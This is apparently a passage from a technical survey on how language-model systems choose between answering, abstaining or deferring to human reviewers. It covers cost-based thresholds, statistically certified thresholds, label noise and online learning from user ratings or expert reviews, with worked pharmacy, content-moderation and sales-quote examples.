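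DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used this kind of inference on eight language models. They gave each model an estimate of its prediction's accuracy, then let it either act on the prediction or escalate to a person. The tasks came from records of real decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The implied threshold was the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, which therefore acted as if an error were about twice as bad as a review. For Llama 3.3 70B it was over 100%, so the model would have escalated more than half the time at any level of accuracy.

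Telling a model the costs only partly fixes this. When told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 75.8% of cases, up from 64.7%, and in 87.1% with more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B without extended reasoning improved only from 62.0% to 63.9%.

A company or regulator can also set the costs by policy, often indirectly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces unknown costs with limits on the share of cases that the system may reject. Such limits are easy to enforce, but they imply a cost per error that people may not have examined. If a cap on deferrals forces the pharmacy's threshold down to 0.90, the pharmacy is acting as if a wrong answer costs $50.

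A limit on the error rate has a different weakness because it applies to the average. A 5% limit allows a set of 100 answers in which 90 each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other ten each have a 41% chance. Chow's rule would send those ten to a reviewer whenever an error costs more than about two and a half times as much as a review.

### Content moderation

A platform that moderates comments can mistakenly leave up a harmful comment or remove a harmless one. In Yadav's main example, the first error costs 5 units, the second costs 1, and a human review costs 0.5. Under Chow's rule, applied to each action, the system must be 90% sure that a comment is harmless before leaving it up, but only 50% sure that it is harmful before removing it. Comments with a 10% to 50% chance of being harmful go to a person. Someone who thinks wrongful removal is as bad as leaving harm online would require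 90% certainty for both actions. Yadav calls how to weigh the two errors a contested value judgment, which data on the model's accuracy cannot settle.

The costs also determine which comments are worth reviewing. Yadav used 142,658 comments labelled by human raters and treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was harmful. When raters split evenly, removing the comment costs 0.5 units on average, the same as a review, so reviewing it doesn't lower the average cost. Yet these may be the satirical or coded comments that a platform most wants a person to judge.

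Yadav found that a cheap commercial model's confidence helped reduce costs but was no better than chance at identifying the comments that most divided raters (AUROC 0.46). A second score, based on the model's uncertainty about six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, identified them better (AUROC 0.75). But using this second score to choose which comments to send to reviewers reduced costs no more than choosing at random. Before choosing a score, a platform therefore has to decide whether its reviewers should catch expensive errors or settle disputed cases.

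In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a moderation system that asks a language model whether a post falls into a category such as hate or violence. The model replies with one of four digits, which stand for no, yes, not enough evidence, and a policy definition that doesn't settle the case. A regression trained on labelled posts then estimates the probability that the model's decision is right. It uses the probabilities of the digits, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose one of the two inconclusive answers.

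The design handles the two inconclusive answers differently. If a video has no transcript or an unclear image, the design sends it to a senior reviewer. If the guidelines don't cover the case, the design alerts the people who write them, since a clearer rule would also settle similar posts in future. Adding these answers to the signals reduced costs, most clearly for two small Gemini models. The study did not test whether the routing helped actual reviewers.

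Bachar and colleagues calculated the cost of a review from moderators' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the revenue lost when customers leave, so harm to people who see a violent post counts only if it drives customers away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so Chow's rule gives a certainty threshold of just 0.36.

The test on English text scored about 900 of the model's decisions against annotators' labels, and 150 were wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini. The last row is recalculated from the published figures.

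| | No review | Best single signal | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions deferred | 0% | 37% | 16% |
| Reported cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Cost of reviews and missed errors | $127 | Over $200 | About $120 |

The reported costs are too low because the study's formula counts each caught error twice. A missed error costs about $0.85 and a review about $0.54. Deferring a wrong decision already removes $0.85 from the cost of missed errors, but the formula then subtracts another $0.85 as a credit. Without the credit, the combined signals still do much better than the best single signal, because they require fewer than half as many reviews. They save very little compared with having no reviews, as expected when a review costs nearly two thirds as much as the error it might prevent.

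The results on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages were more mixed. By the study's formula, combining the signals reduced the cost for GPT-4o mini from $37 to $22 but made no difference for the open model Qwen3-14B.

### Sales quotes

Most mistakes in sales quotes are also tolerable. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) built an assistant that responds when a business customer asks for a discount, a different quantity or more time to pay. It decides whether to commit to the new terms and whether to involve a manager.

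Liu and Du set a maximum error rate instead of assigning a cost to errors. On simulated data, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 10% of accepted decisions were wrong. For the decision to commit, this was 0.739, which under Chow's rule implies that an error is 3.8 times as costly as a salesperson's review. A second, slower model that handled the uncertain cases needed a threshold of 0.997 to meet the same limit, which suggests that it was overconfident.

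Fixed rules cover decisions where a mistake would cost more. Any quote with a discount above 8% or a profit margin below 5% goes to a manager, whatever the model's confidence. In a test of 1,512 simulated decisions, these rules sent 42.5% to the manager. Another 19.5% went to the salesperson, and the assistant made the remaining 38.0% itself. Software, rather than a person, judged the results by working out the right decisions from the next day's costs.

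The assistant was right about whether to commit in 89.4% of the decisions it settled, the same rate as a system that used only the pricing rules. It made 15 commitments whose margin later fell below the minimum, against 26 for the rules alone. It did so by passing 53 of the decisions to the manager, 11 of them with good reason. Liu and Du did not price the manager's time. On these figures, the extra escalations were worthwhile only if one bad commitment costs the firm more than about five consultations with the manager.

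## Choosing a threshold from a sample that people have reviewed

Liu and Du chose thresholds at which the error rate observed on simulated decisions met a 10% limit. But a sample may by chance contain fewer errors than usual, and the threshold will then let through more errors than the operator permits. Adding a margin to the observed error rate guards against this. The procedure uses confidence scores only to rank the answers, so it works even if the scores are badly calibrated.

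### The procedure step by step

Suppose the pharmacy accepts a risk of up to 5% on routine questions.

1. The pharmacy draws 1,000 of the chatbot's past answers at random.
2. Pharmacists mark each answer right or wrong without seeing its score.
3. An analyst sorts the answers by score. For each of five thresholds fixed in advance, the analyst computes the error rate among the answers at or above it.
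4. The analyst puts an upper confidence bound on each error rate.
5. The pharmacy adopts the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than 5%.

The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If *k* of *n* answers are wrong, the 95% bound is the error rate *p* at which a sample of *n* answers would contain *k* or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

P(at most *k* errors in *n* answers, given error rate *p*) = 0.05

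The pharmacy's results might look like this:

| Threshold | Answers at or above it | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 16 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.70 | 750 | 27 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 43 | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The pharmacy would choose a threshold of 0.60 if it considered only the observed error rate, and the chatbot would answer 90% of questions. Using the 95% bound instead would raise the threshold to 0.70 and reduce the share answered to 75%.

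### Correcting for several thresholds

For any one threshold, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error rate is above the 95% bound. With five thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 25%. Picking the lowest threshold that passes also favours thresholds where the sample's error rate was below the true rate by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. Each of the five bounds then has a 1% chance of being too low, so the analyst uses the 99% column. The lowest threshold that passes is now 0.80, and coverage falls to 60%.

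The analyst can avoid this loss by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stopping at the first failure. The analyst then adopts an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example, this method gives 0.70 without correction. The first threshold needs enough answers above it, because 58 answers are too few to support a 5% limit even if none contains an error.

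Published experiments don't always follow these rules. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the Bonferroni correction to prove their guarantee but leave it out of their experiments. They justify this by citing fixed-order testing, but their algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set two thresholds for a model that judges other models' answers, one for its first verdict and one for a second verdict after a web search. Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main method searches all pairs. They report a corrected version separately.

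In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials in which they calibrated three models on half of a set of school science questions and tested them on the other half. A standard method that chose from 100 thresholds without correcting for the search exceeded its 10% risk limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although it was meant to do so in at most 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the uncorrected search and chance variation in the test half probably contributed too.

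### Guarantees that hold only on average

With the correction, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that the threshold it adopted meets the limit. Some conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee, that the risk meets the limit on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. Conformal methods assume that the next case is exchangeable with those in the sample, meaning it could equally well have been one of them.

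One rule of this kind accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one is at most the permitted risk times the number of answers. At 0.60, the loosest threshold, the pharmacy has 43 errors. Adding one gives 44, which is below the limit of 0.05 × 900 = 45, so the threshold passes.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that this rule can miss even its average target. They constructed a case with 25 calibration answers in which the risk was 20.8%, above the 20% limit. The error rate can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so the loosest threshold that passes may pass by luck.

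The safer version starts from a strict threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it only slightly. This can greatly reduce the number of questions a model answers. On a set of trivia questions with a 20% limit on the error rate, Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% of questions under the safer version and 34.7% under the original rule. The original rule also met the limit in that test, with an error rate of 19.9%.

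*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) presents another method, but it controls the risk only as the sample grows very large, so it is little help to a pharmacy with a few hundred marked answers.

### How many answers people have to review

If the true error rate is *r*, the chance that *n* answers are all right is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To support an error rate below *r* with 95% confidence, reviewers need a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

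*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *r*)

For a 1% limit, *n* is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. A single error or a search over several thresholds raises the number:

| Permitted risk | No errors found | One error found | No errors, corrected for 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 5,989 |

These figures count only answers above the threshold. If 60% of answers are above it, pharmacists would have to mark about 5,000 randomly drawn answers to get 2,995 that count, which would cost about $25,000 at $5 per review. It is cheaper to choose one threshold using a small pilot sample, then draw a fresh sample only from the answers above it. The analyst also doesn't need to correct for testing several thresholds, because the fresh sample tests only one.

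A system also needs a true error rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 299 answers is only 22%.

A small clinic that wants fewer than one error in 1,000 may not see the 3,000 questions of one type that it needs to review in a year. Before it has enough, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the clinic would have to start again. A review of 250 cases, the number in one stage of Utah's prescribing pilot, could only show that the error rate is below 1.2%, even if it found no errors. If an operator can't review enough cases to show that errors are as rare as they have to be, it has no statistical basis for letting the model answer alone, however high the model's confidence.

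### Marking free text as right or wrong

The procedure needs every answer marked right or wrong, and requiring an exact match with the reference answer is too strict for free text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, give the example of a question about who plays Draco Malfoy. The reference answer names Thomas Andrew Felton and the model's answer names Tom Felton, so an exact comparison counts the model's answer as an error.

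Lee and colleagues used entailment labels to solve this problem. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The labeller rewrites the reference answer as a full sentence, then marks the model's answer correct if it entails that sentence. Lee and colleagues labelled 7,374 answers from Alpaca-7B and 4,595 from GPT-3.5-Turbo by hand. With exact comparison, they could not certify a risk of 25% for either model. With the human labels, they certified this risk at a coverage of 75% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 30% for Alpaca-7B.

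To save work, they also had a separate model label 10,000 further answers from each of the two, and used the human labels to limit how often that model could wrongly accept an answer. This needed only three quarters of the human labels used for calibration and gave almost the same coverage, 73% and 32%.

An answer can pass an entailment test and still contain an error that matters. An answer that gives the right dose and adds that the drug is safe with alcohol still entails the right dose, so it counts as correct even if the addition is false. Labellers may also apply the test loosely. Lee and colleagues count as correct an answer that says a film came out in 2008, although the reference gives 25 December 2008 and the year doesn't entail the full date. A labeller who was equally lenient about dosing could accept "twice a day" when the reference also gives the amount.

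Dong and Shinnou automatically marked a free-text answer correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. An answer that gave the wrong dose but otherwise matched the reference might well pass this test.

### Two attempts to certify thresholds

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether small models' stated confidence could be used to decide when to defer to a person. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Shen chose thresholds on 200 questions from each set, using Clopper–Pearson bounds with the Bonferroni correction. The answers were marked using answer keys, and no person handled the deferred questions.

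With a permitted risk of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a threshold:

| Model and questions | Coverage on the test set | Risk on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination passed at the 10% limit. The small size of the calibration set explains much of this. With 20 thresholds to correct for, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most eight mistakes and still pass. Qwen2.5-14B got 8.2% of the science test questions wrong, or about 16 in 200, so its true error rate was probably within the limit. Shen would have needed about 2,100 questions to prove this at that error rate.

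Stricter thresholds couldn't make up for the small sample, because the models' stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was about 0.5 for the smallest models and never above 0.66.

Dong and Shinnou used larger samples and a better signal, semantic entropy computed from ten answers per question. They tested seven open models on trivia and common-sense questions, with half the questions for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the random split 100 times. They compared the Clopper–Pearson bound with a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality:

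bound = observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here δ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low, and the logarithm is natural. The Hoeffding bound is much looser when errors are rare. For 300 answers with no errors and δ = 0.05, it is 7.1%, compared with 1.0% for Clopper–Pearson. To support a 1% limit with the Hoeffding bound, reviewers would need almost 15,000 flawless answers. The difference shows in the results for trivia questions with a 5% limit:

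| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Splits with no certified threshold, Hoeffding | Splits with no certified threshold, Clopper–Pearson | Coverage when certified, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 52 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 30% |

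When most attempts to certify a threshold fail, the few that succeed deserve suspicion. On the common-sense questions, Vicuna 13B received a threshold for the 5% limit in 14 of 100 splits, and its error rate on the test questions in those splits averaged 5.5%. A 95% guarantee allows this even when correctly applied, because every refusal to certify counts as a success. If 86 of 100 attempts end in refusal and five produce an unsafe threshold, the guarantee holds, but five of the 14 thresholds issued are unsafe. An operator who keeps drawing new samples until one passes will eventually get a threshold by luck.

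### Changed questions, groups and faulty marks

The guarantee applies only if future questions resemble the sample. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the questions about misconceptions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. If the mix of questions keeps changing, the operator has to keep adjusting the threshold.

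The limit also applies only to the average, so a threshold can meet it even if the error rate is high for one group of patients. If all 16 errors above the pharmacy's 0.80 threshold were among 60 answers to patients with weak kidneys, the error rate for those patients would be 27%.

Salem and colleagues tested whether an average guarantee holds when the mix of groups changes. After they changed the proportions of easy and hard questions, a single threshold exceeded its 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set a separate threshold for each difficulty level, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. With the original mix of questions, this removed all observed violations for two of the three models, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B. Separate thresholds also require enough marked answers in every group. With a 10% limit and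 five groups, each group needs at least 44 marked answers, even if all of them are right.

Finally, random mistakes by reviewers usually make the threshold stricter. If pharmacists accidentally reversed 5% of their marks, the 600 answers above 0.80 would appear to contain about 44 errors instead of 16, and the threshold would fail. This happens because there are far more right answers to mark wrong than wrong answers to mark right. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports a test of this effect on claims that a model made about images. Reversing 15% of the calibration marks raised abstention from 25% to 77% and lowered the true error rate from 5.4% to less than 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026) reports a similar test on human preference labels, in which reversing 20% of the labels reduced coverage to almost zero in many settings.

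Mistakes that all go in one direction are more dangerous. If pharmacists miss half the wrong doses, a threshold certified at 5% may have a true risk of 10%, and a larger sample marked the same way won't reveal it. A second pharmacist could recheck some of the approved answers, which would catch careless mistakes but not a misconception that both pharmacists share.

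## Learning the threshold during use

An operator can let the system adjust the threshold as feedback arrives, instead of reviewing a new sample each time the questions or the model change. Adjusting the threshold this way is difficult because the threshold determines which feedback the system receives.

### What each decision reveals

The pharmacy's feedback is selective because patients can rate only the answers they receive and pharmacists judge only the drafts that the system defers. If the system abstains, nobody judges the draft.

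Feedback that covers only the chosen action is called bandit feedback, after gamblers who see only the payout of the slot machine they play. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) contrasts it with full information, where the system learns the loss that every available action would have produced. Some applications come close to full information. For example, a hotel finds out whether a guest cancels no matter who made the forecast. A pharmacy has no such outcome to observe. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a system that defers learns only whether the expert it chose was right and what the consultation cost.

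Feedback can also arrive late. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform where moderators review only the posts that an algorithm sends them. Their reviews help train the algorithm, but posts wait in a queue, so a backlog delays the feedback. Earlier work on learning to defer assumed a fixed penalty per review and an immediate answer.

Two recent algorithms deal with opposite halves of the problem:

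| | If the model answers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| ExAUL | A user rates the answer | It abstains and gets no feedback |
| KL-PBD | No feedback | An expert reviews the case, perhaps after a wait |

### ExAUL: learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, start with 1,000 candidate thresholds, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Each has a weight, and all the weights are equal at first. For every question, ExAUL draws one threshold at random, favouring those with more weight. The model answers if its score reaches that threshold and otherwise says it doesn't know. ExAUL then calculates a loss and reduces the weights of thresholds that did badly:

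loss = (*a* + λ*d*) / (1 + λ)

Here *a* is 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers. The term *d* covers errors: it is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and equal to the target error rate for an abstention. The constant λ sets how much errors matter compared with abstentions, and Lee, Jung and Park use the square root of the number of questions. With 15,000 questions and a target of 10%, λ is about 122, which gives these losses:

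| Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 |
| Abstention | 0.107 |
| Wrong answer | 0.992 |

This works like Chow's rule, with abstention in place of a review. Abstaining has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of error is above 10.8%. Giving an answer with a 15% chance of being wrong therefore has a higher expected loss than abstaining, even if the other answers are accurate enough to keep the average error rate below 10%. As a result, ExAUL can be stricter than its target requires.

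ExAUL can use one rating to evaluate many thresholds. Suppose it draws a threshold of 0.60, the model gives its answer with a score of 0.72, and the user clicks thumbs down. Any of the 720 thresholds up to 0.72 would have produced the same answer and rating, so ExAUL assigns each of them a loss of 0.992. If it had drawn 0.80, the model would have abstained, as it would have at any of the 280 thresholds above 0.72. ExAUL would then assign each of those 280 a loss of 0.107 but get no information about the other 720.

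Low thresholds that ExAUL rarely draws would then look better than they are, because it would rarely observe their errors. To correct for this, it divides each loss by the total probability of the thresholds that share it, plus a small constant that keeps the result from getting too large. If the 720 thresholds have a combined probability of 20%, the loss is multiplied by almost five, which roughly makes up for the four rounds in five when ExAUL doesn't observe it. With the settings above, one thumbs down then cuts their weights by about 10%.

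Sharing ratings makes learning much faster. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lee, Jung and Park set a target error rate of 20% and gave GPT-5.4 30,000 questions:

| Method | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|
| No abstention | 28.2% |
| Each rating informs only the threshold drawn | 24.6% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% |
| Correctness known for every question | 16.6% |

The last row suggests that deferring has an advantage over abstaining. If pharmacists graded the chatbot's draft each time it deferred, and patients rated every answer it sent, each question would provide feedback on all 1,000 thresholds.

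ExAUL has to show people doubtful answers in order to learn. At the start, an answer with a score of 0.30 has a 30% chance of reaching the user. That may be acceptable for trivia, but a pharmacy would have to remove the low thresholds from the list before any patient used the system.

ExAUL's guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an opponent who watches the system's decisions. A guarantee from a fixed sample doesn't cover such sequences, but ExAUL's is much looser. For 15,000 questions and a target error rate of 10%, the formula ensures with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 21% if the model answers every question, or about 30% if it answers half. Lowering the limit to 11% would take about 1.7 million questions.

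### How ExAUL performed with simulated users

The test closest to ordinary use was a simulated dialogue. One copy of GPT-5.4-mini asked questions about a passage of text, moving to a new passage when it had finished or after ten turns. GPT-5.4 answered, and another copy of GPT-5.4-mini rated the answers. After 15,000 questions, about 11% of the answers given were wrong, compared with 19% without abstention. The error rate was still slightly above the 10% target, but it had been falling steadily, and it includes mistakes from the early rounds, when ExAUL was choosing thresholds almost at random.

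No human users took part. In the tests on fixed question sets, GPT-5.4-nano rated each answer using the reference answer, and its ratings agreed with human annotations on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses. The simulated users rated every answer, but many patients won't rate the chatbot at all, and those who do won't have a reference answer.

Lee, Jung and Park also reversed some of the ratings at random. With a target error rate of 20%, the actual rate was at most 20.8% when they reversed up to 10% of the ratings, and at most 22.9% when they reversed 20%. Patients' mistakes would be less random. Nearly everyone may give a thumbs up to a plausible wrong dose, and ExAUL would then learn to let such answers through.

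Another test applied the method to paragraphs, treating each factual claim as a separate question. ExAUL reduced the share of contradicted claims from 47.8% to 25.4%, below the target of 30%, but kept only 31.8% of the claims. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the paragraphs, extracted the claims and judged them. The test excluded claims that could not be verified, so it did not measure unsupported statements, which also count as hallucinations under the definition used here.

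### When the mix of questions changes

Lee, Jung and Park tested how ExAUL handles a sudden change by switching from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to the harder Natural Questions. ExAUL kept the error rate under control, while errors rose sharply in the version that doesn't share ratings. When the stream switched to medical exam questions, ExAUL stayed close to its target by abstaining more often.

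A permanent mixture was more difficult. The next test used 60,000 questions and a 10% target, with the two sets mixed at random throughout:

| Share from Natural Questions | GPT-5.4 error rate | Llama 3.1 8B error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The overall error rate exceeded the target once the harder questions were in the majority. Across these tests, including versions where one set followed the other, the error rate stayed at roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. Lee, Jung and Park attribute the rise to the difficulty of the questions rather than to a failure of the learner, since neither set had a higher error rate when it was in the minority. But someone who asks only the harder kind of question gets up to twice the target error rate, even when the overall rate meets the target.

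Part of the problem is the score, which measures agreement among five sampled answers. GPT-5.4 got the highest possible score on 44.5% of Natural Questions, and 14.8% of those answers were wrong. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so the system could meet a 10% error target on Natural Questions alone only by abstaining on all of them. A separate learner for each type of question would need enough feedback on every type, as separate thresholds would.

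Changing the score has a similar effect to changing the questions. When Lee, Jung and Park switched the score from agreement to token probability halfway through a stream of 30,000 questions, the error rate did not always fall below the target. It came closer with 180,000 questions.

### KL-PBD: learning from expert reviews

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that gets no ratings from users. It learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and an expert eventually reviews it. The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, groups answers by score and estimates each group's accuracy from the completed reviews. In the experiments, a model answered each question 20 times, so the score was one of 21 levels of agreement from 0% to 100%.

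The algorithm applies Chow's rule to the estimated accuracy *h* of answers with a given score, rather than to the score itself. If *E* is the loss from a wrong answer and *M* the total loss from deferring, including the delay that one more case adds to the queue, the system defers when *h* is below 1 − *M*/*E*. The score doesn't have to be calibrated or even rank the answers correctly, because the system can defer at 60% agreement and answer at 50% if the reviews support that.

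A system can get stuck if it estimates *h* with a plain average, the share of reviewed answers that were right. Suppose answers at one score are right only 60% of the time, and the system needs 70% to answer. If the first review finds a right answer, the average is 100%, so the system stops deferring at that score, gets no more reviews, and keeps that estimate indefinitely. If the average is too low instead, the system keeps deferring, and new reviews raise it.

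KL-PBD therefore uses a pessimistic estimate. If *n* reviews at a score show an average accuracy of *p*, it takes the lowest accuracy *q* for which

*n* × kl(*p*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*,

where *T* is the total number of questions and

kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The kl term measures how badly a true accuracy of *q* would fit the observed average. Multiplying by *n* makes the fit matter more as reviews accumulate, so the estimate rises towards the average. For 100,000 questions and an observed accuracy of 90%, it develops like this:

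| Completed reviews | Right | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.84 |

If the threshold were 0.75, the system would need about 190 reviews at this score before it answered on its own. The closer the true accuracy is to the threshold, the more reviews the system needs. At 79% accuracy, it would need more than 3,000.

A less cautious variant, KL-PBD+, replaces the right-hand side of the inequality with the logarithm of the number of questions seen at that score divided by the number reviewed. A score that comes up often but is rarely reviewed therefore becomes suspect again. This variant had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

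The plain average performed erratically. Saketos and colleagues ran it 100 times with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on competition mathematics, using 100,000 questions per run. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a system that knew the accuracy at every score from the start. Counting a wrong answer as a loss of 1, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across the runs. Runs that deferred less had more regret, as you would expect if they had stopped deferring too early.

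### Why the threshold falls as the backlog grows

Each deferred case adds to the wait for the cases that come after it. In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and every waiting case cost 0.03 per round. One question arrived in each round, and the expert had a 35% chance of finishing a case. The table gives the threshold if the only extra cost of deferring is the waiting that one more case causes, with no further cases sent to the queue:

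| Cases already waiting | Review cost | Extra waiting cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

KL-PBD's calculation also accounts for later questions, for which the expert may be more useful. Saketos and colleagues varied the expert's speed in a test with artificial scores and somewhat different costs. When the expert had a 20% chance of finishing a case in each round, the average threshold was 0.27 and the system got 77% of questions right. When the expert always finished immediately, the threshold was 0.875 and the system got 99% right.

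With Qwen3-4B on medical questions and the slowest expert, two methods that ignored the backlog kept the queue full about half the time. Their regret was more than 200 times that of KL-PBD+.

A backlog also slows learning. In the artificial test, raising the penalty for waiting from 0.005 to 0.5 per round reduced the number of completed reviews from about 25,000 to 11,000 out of 50,000 questions. The system therefore answered more questions on its own and learned less about when to do so.

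A falling threshold makes sense only if a wrong answer is never much worse than a long wait. At a threshold of 0.09, the chatbot would send out a dose with a 10% chance of being right because seven people were ahead in the queue. When the queue is full, at eight cases in the main experiments, KL-PBD has to answer every question, however poor the draft, because it has no option to abstain. A pharmacy would need to add that option, or set a minimum threshold for questions about doses that applies however long the queue is.

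### When full agreement means 79% accuracy

The value of learning from reviews was clearest on MedMCQA, a set of about 187,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. When all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers to a question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Below full agreement, accuracy hardly changed with how many answers agreed. A system that took 90% agreement to mean 90% accuracy would therefore answer questions it should have deferred.

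The table shows the average regret over 100,000 questions:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD+ | 40 | 75 |
| KL-PBD | 100 | 106 |
| Plain average | 2,237 | 2,443 |
| Trusting the score | 2,579 | 1,501 |

Trusting the score led to 20 to 65 times as much regret as KL-PBD+, the best learner. For Qwen3-4B, that regret was equivalent to about 2,600 more wrong answers, compared with 40 for KL-PBD+. Learning from a plain average was hardly better than not learning.

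The advantage was smaller where agreement predicted accuracy well. On competition mathematics, trusting the score led to less regret than KL-PBD for Qwen3-4B, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B it also led to slightly less regret than KL-PBD+. An operator can't know which case applies without reviewing some answers.

As with ExAUL, the feedback was simulated. The benchmarks' answer keys replaced the experts, so the feedback was always correct. Real reviewers make mistakes, and KL-PBD cannot distinguish a reviewer's mistake from the model's. The models were also small, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how accurate a leading 2026 model would be at full agreement.

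KL-PBD also assumes that the accuracy at each score never changes. Once it has accepted a score, it may get no more reviews there, so a change in the model or the questions could go unnoticed. KL-PBD+ rechecks accepted scores, but at longer and longer intervals.

### Audit samples

An audit sample can reveal such a change. Suppose new guidance halves the recommended dose of a drug, but the chatbot still gives the old dose every time, with full agreement among its samples. No threshold will send these answers to a pharmacist. If the pharmacy also reviews a random 40 of the 1,000 answers it sends to patients each week, the results might look like this:

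| | Questions in a week | Reviewed | Draft was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Answered by the chatbot | 1,000 | 40 | 2 |

Each audited answer stands for 25 answers, so the pharmacy can estimate that about 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a risk of 5%. Without the audit, it would know only about the deferred drafts, of which 40% were wrong. Pooling all the reviews gives 82 errors in 240, or 34%, which is also misleading because the deferred drafts were selected for looking doubtful.

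At $5 per review, the audit costs $200 a week. If 5% of the answers are wrong, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 98% chance within two weeks. Early estimates of the error rate are much less certain, since two errors in 40 reviews are compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

Rare errors are harder to find. If one confident answer in 1,000 is wrong, there is about a one in eight chance that a full year of these audits will find no wrong answers. This is another reason to send the most dangerous types of question straight to a pharmacist.

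A system also has to maintain its audit rate over time. One of Saketos and colleagues' comparison methods forces some deferrals at random, with a probability that falls from 20% at the 100th question to 2% at the 10,000th and 0.6% at the 100,000th. The falling rate saves reviews if accuracy is constant, but if the guidance on a drug changes after the 100,000th question, a pharmacy that audits 0.6% of its answers will take nearly seven times as long to notice as one that still audits 4%.

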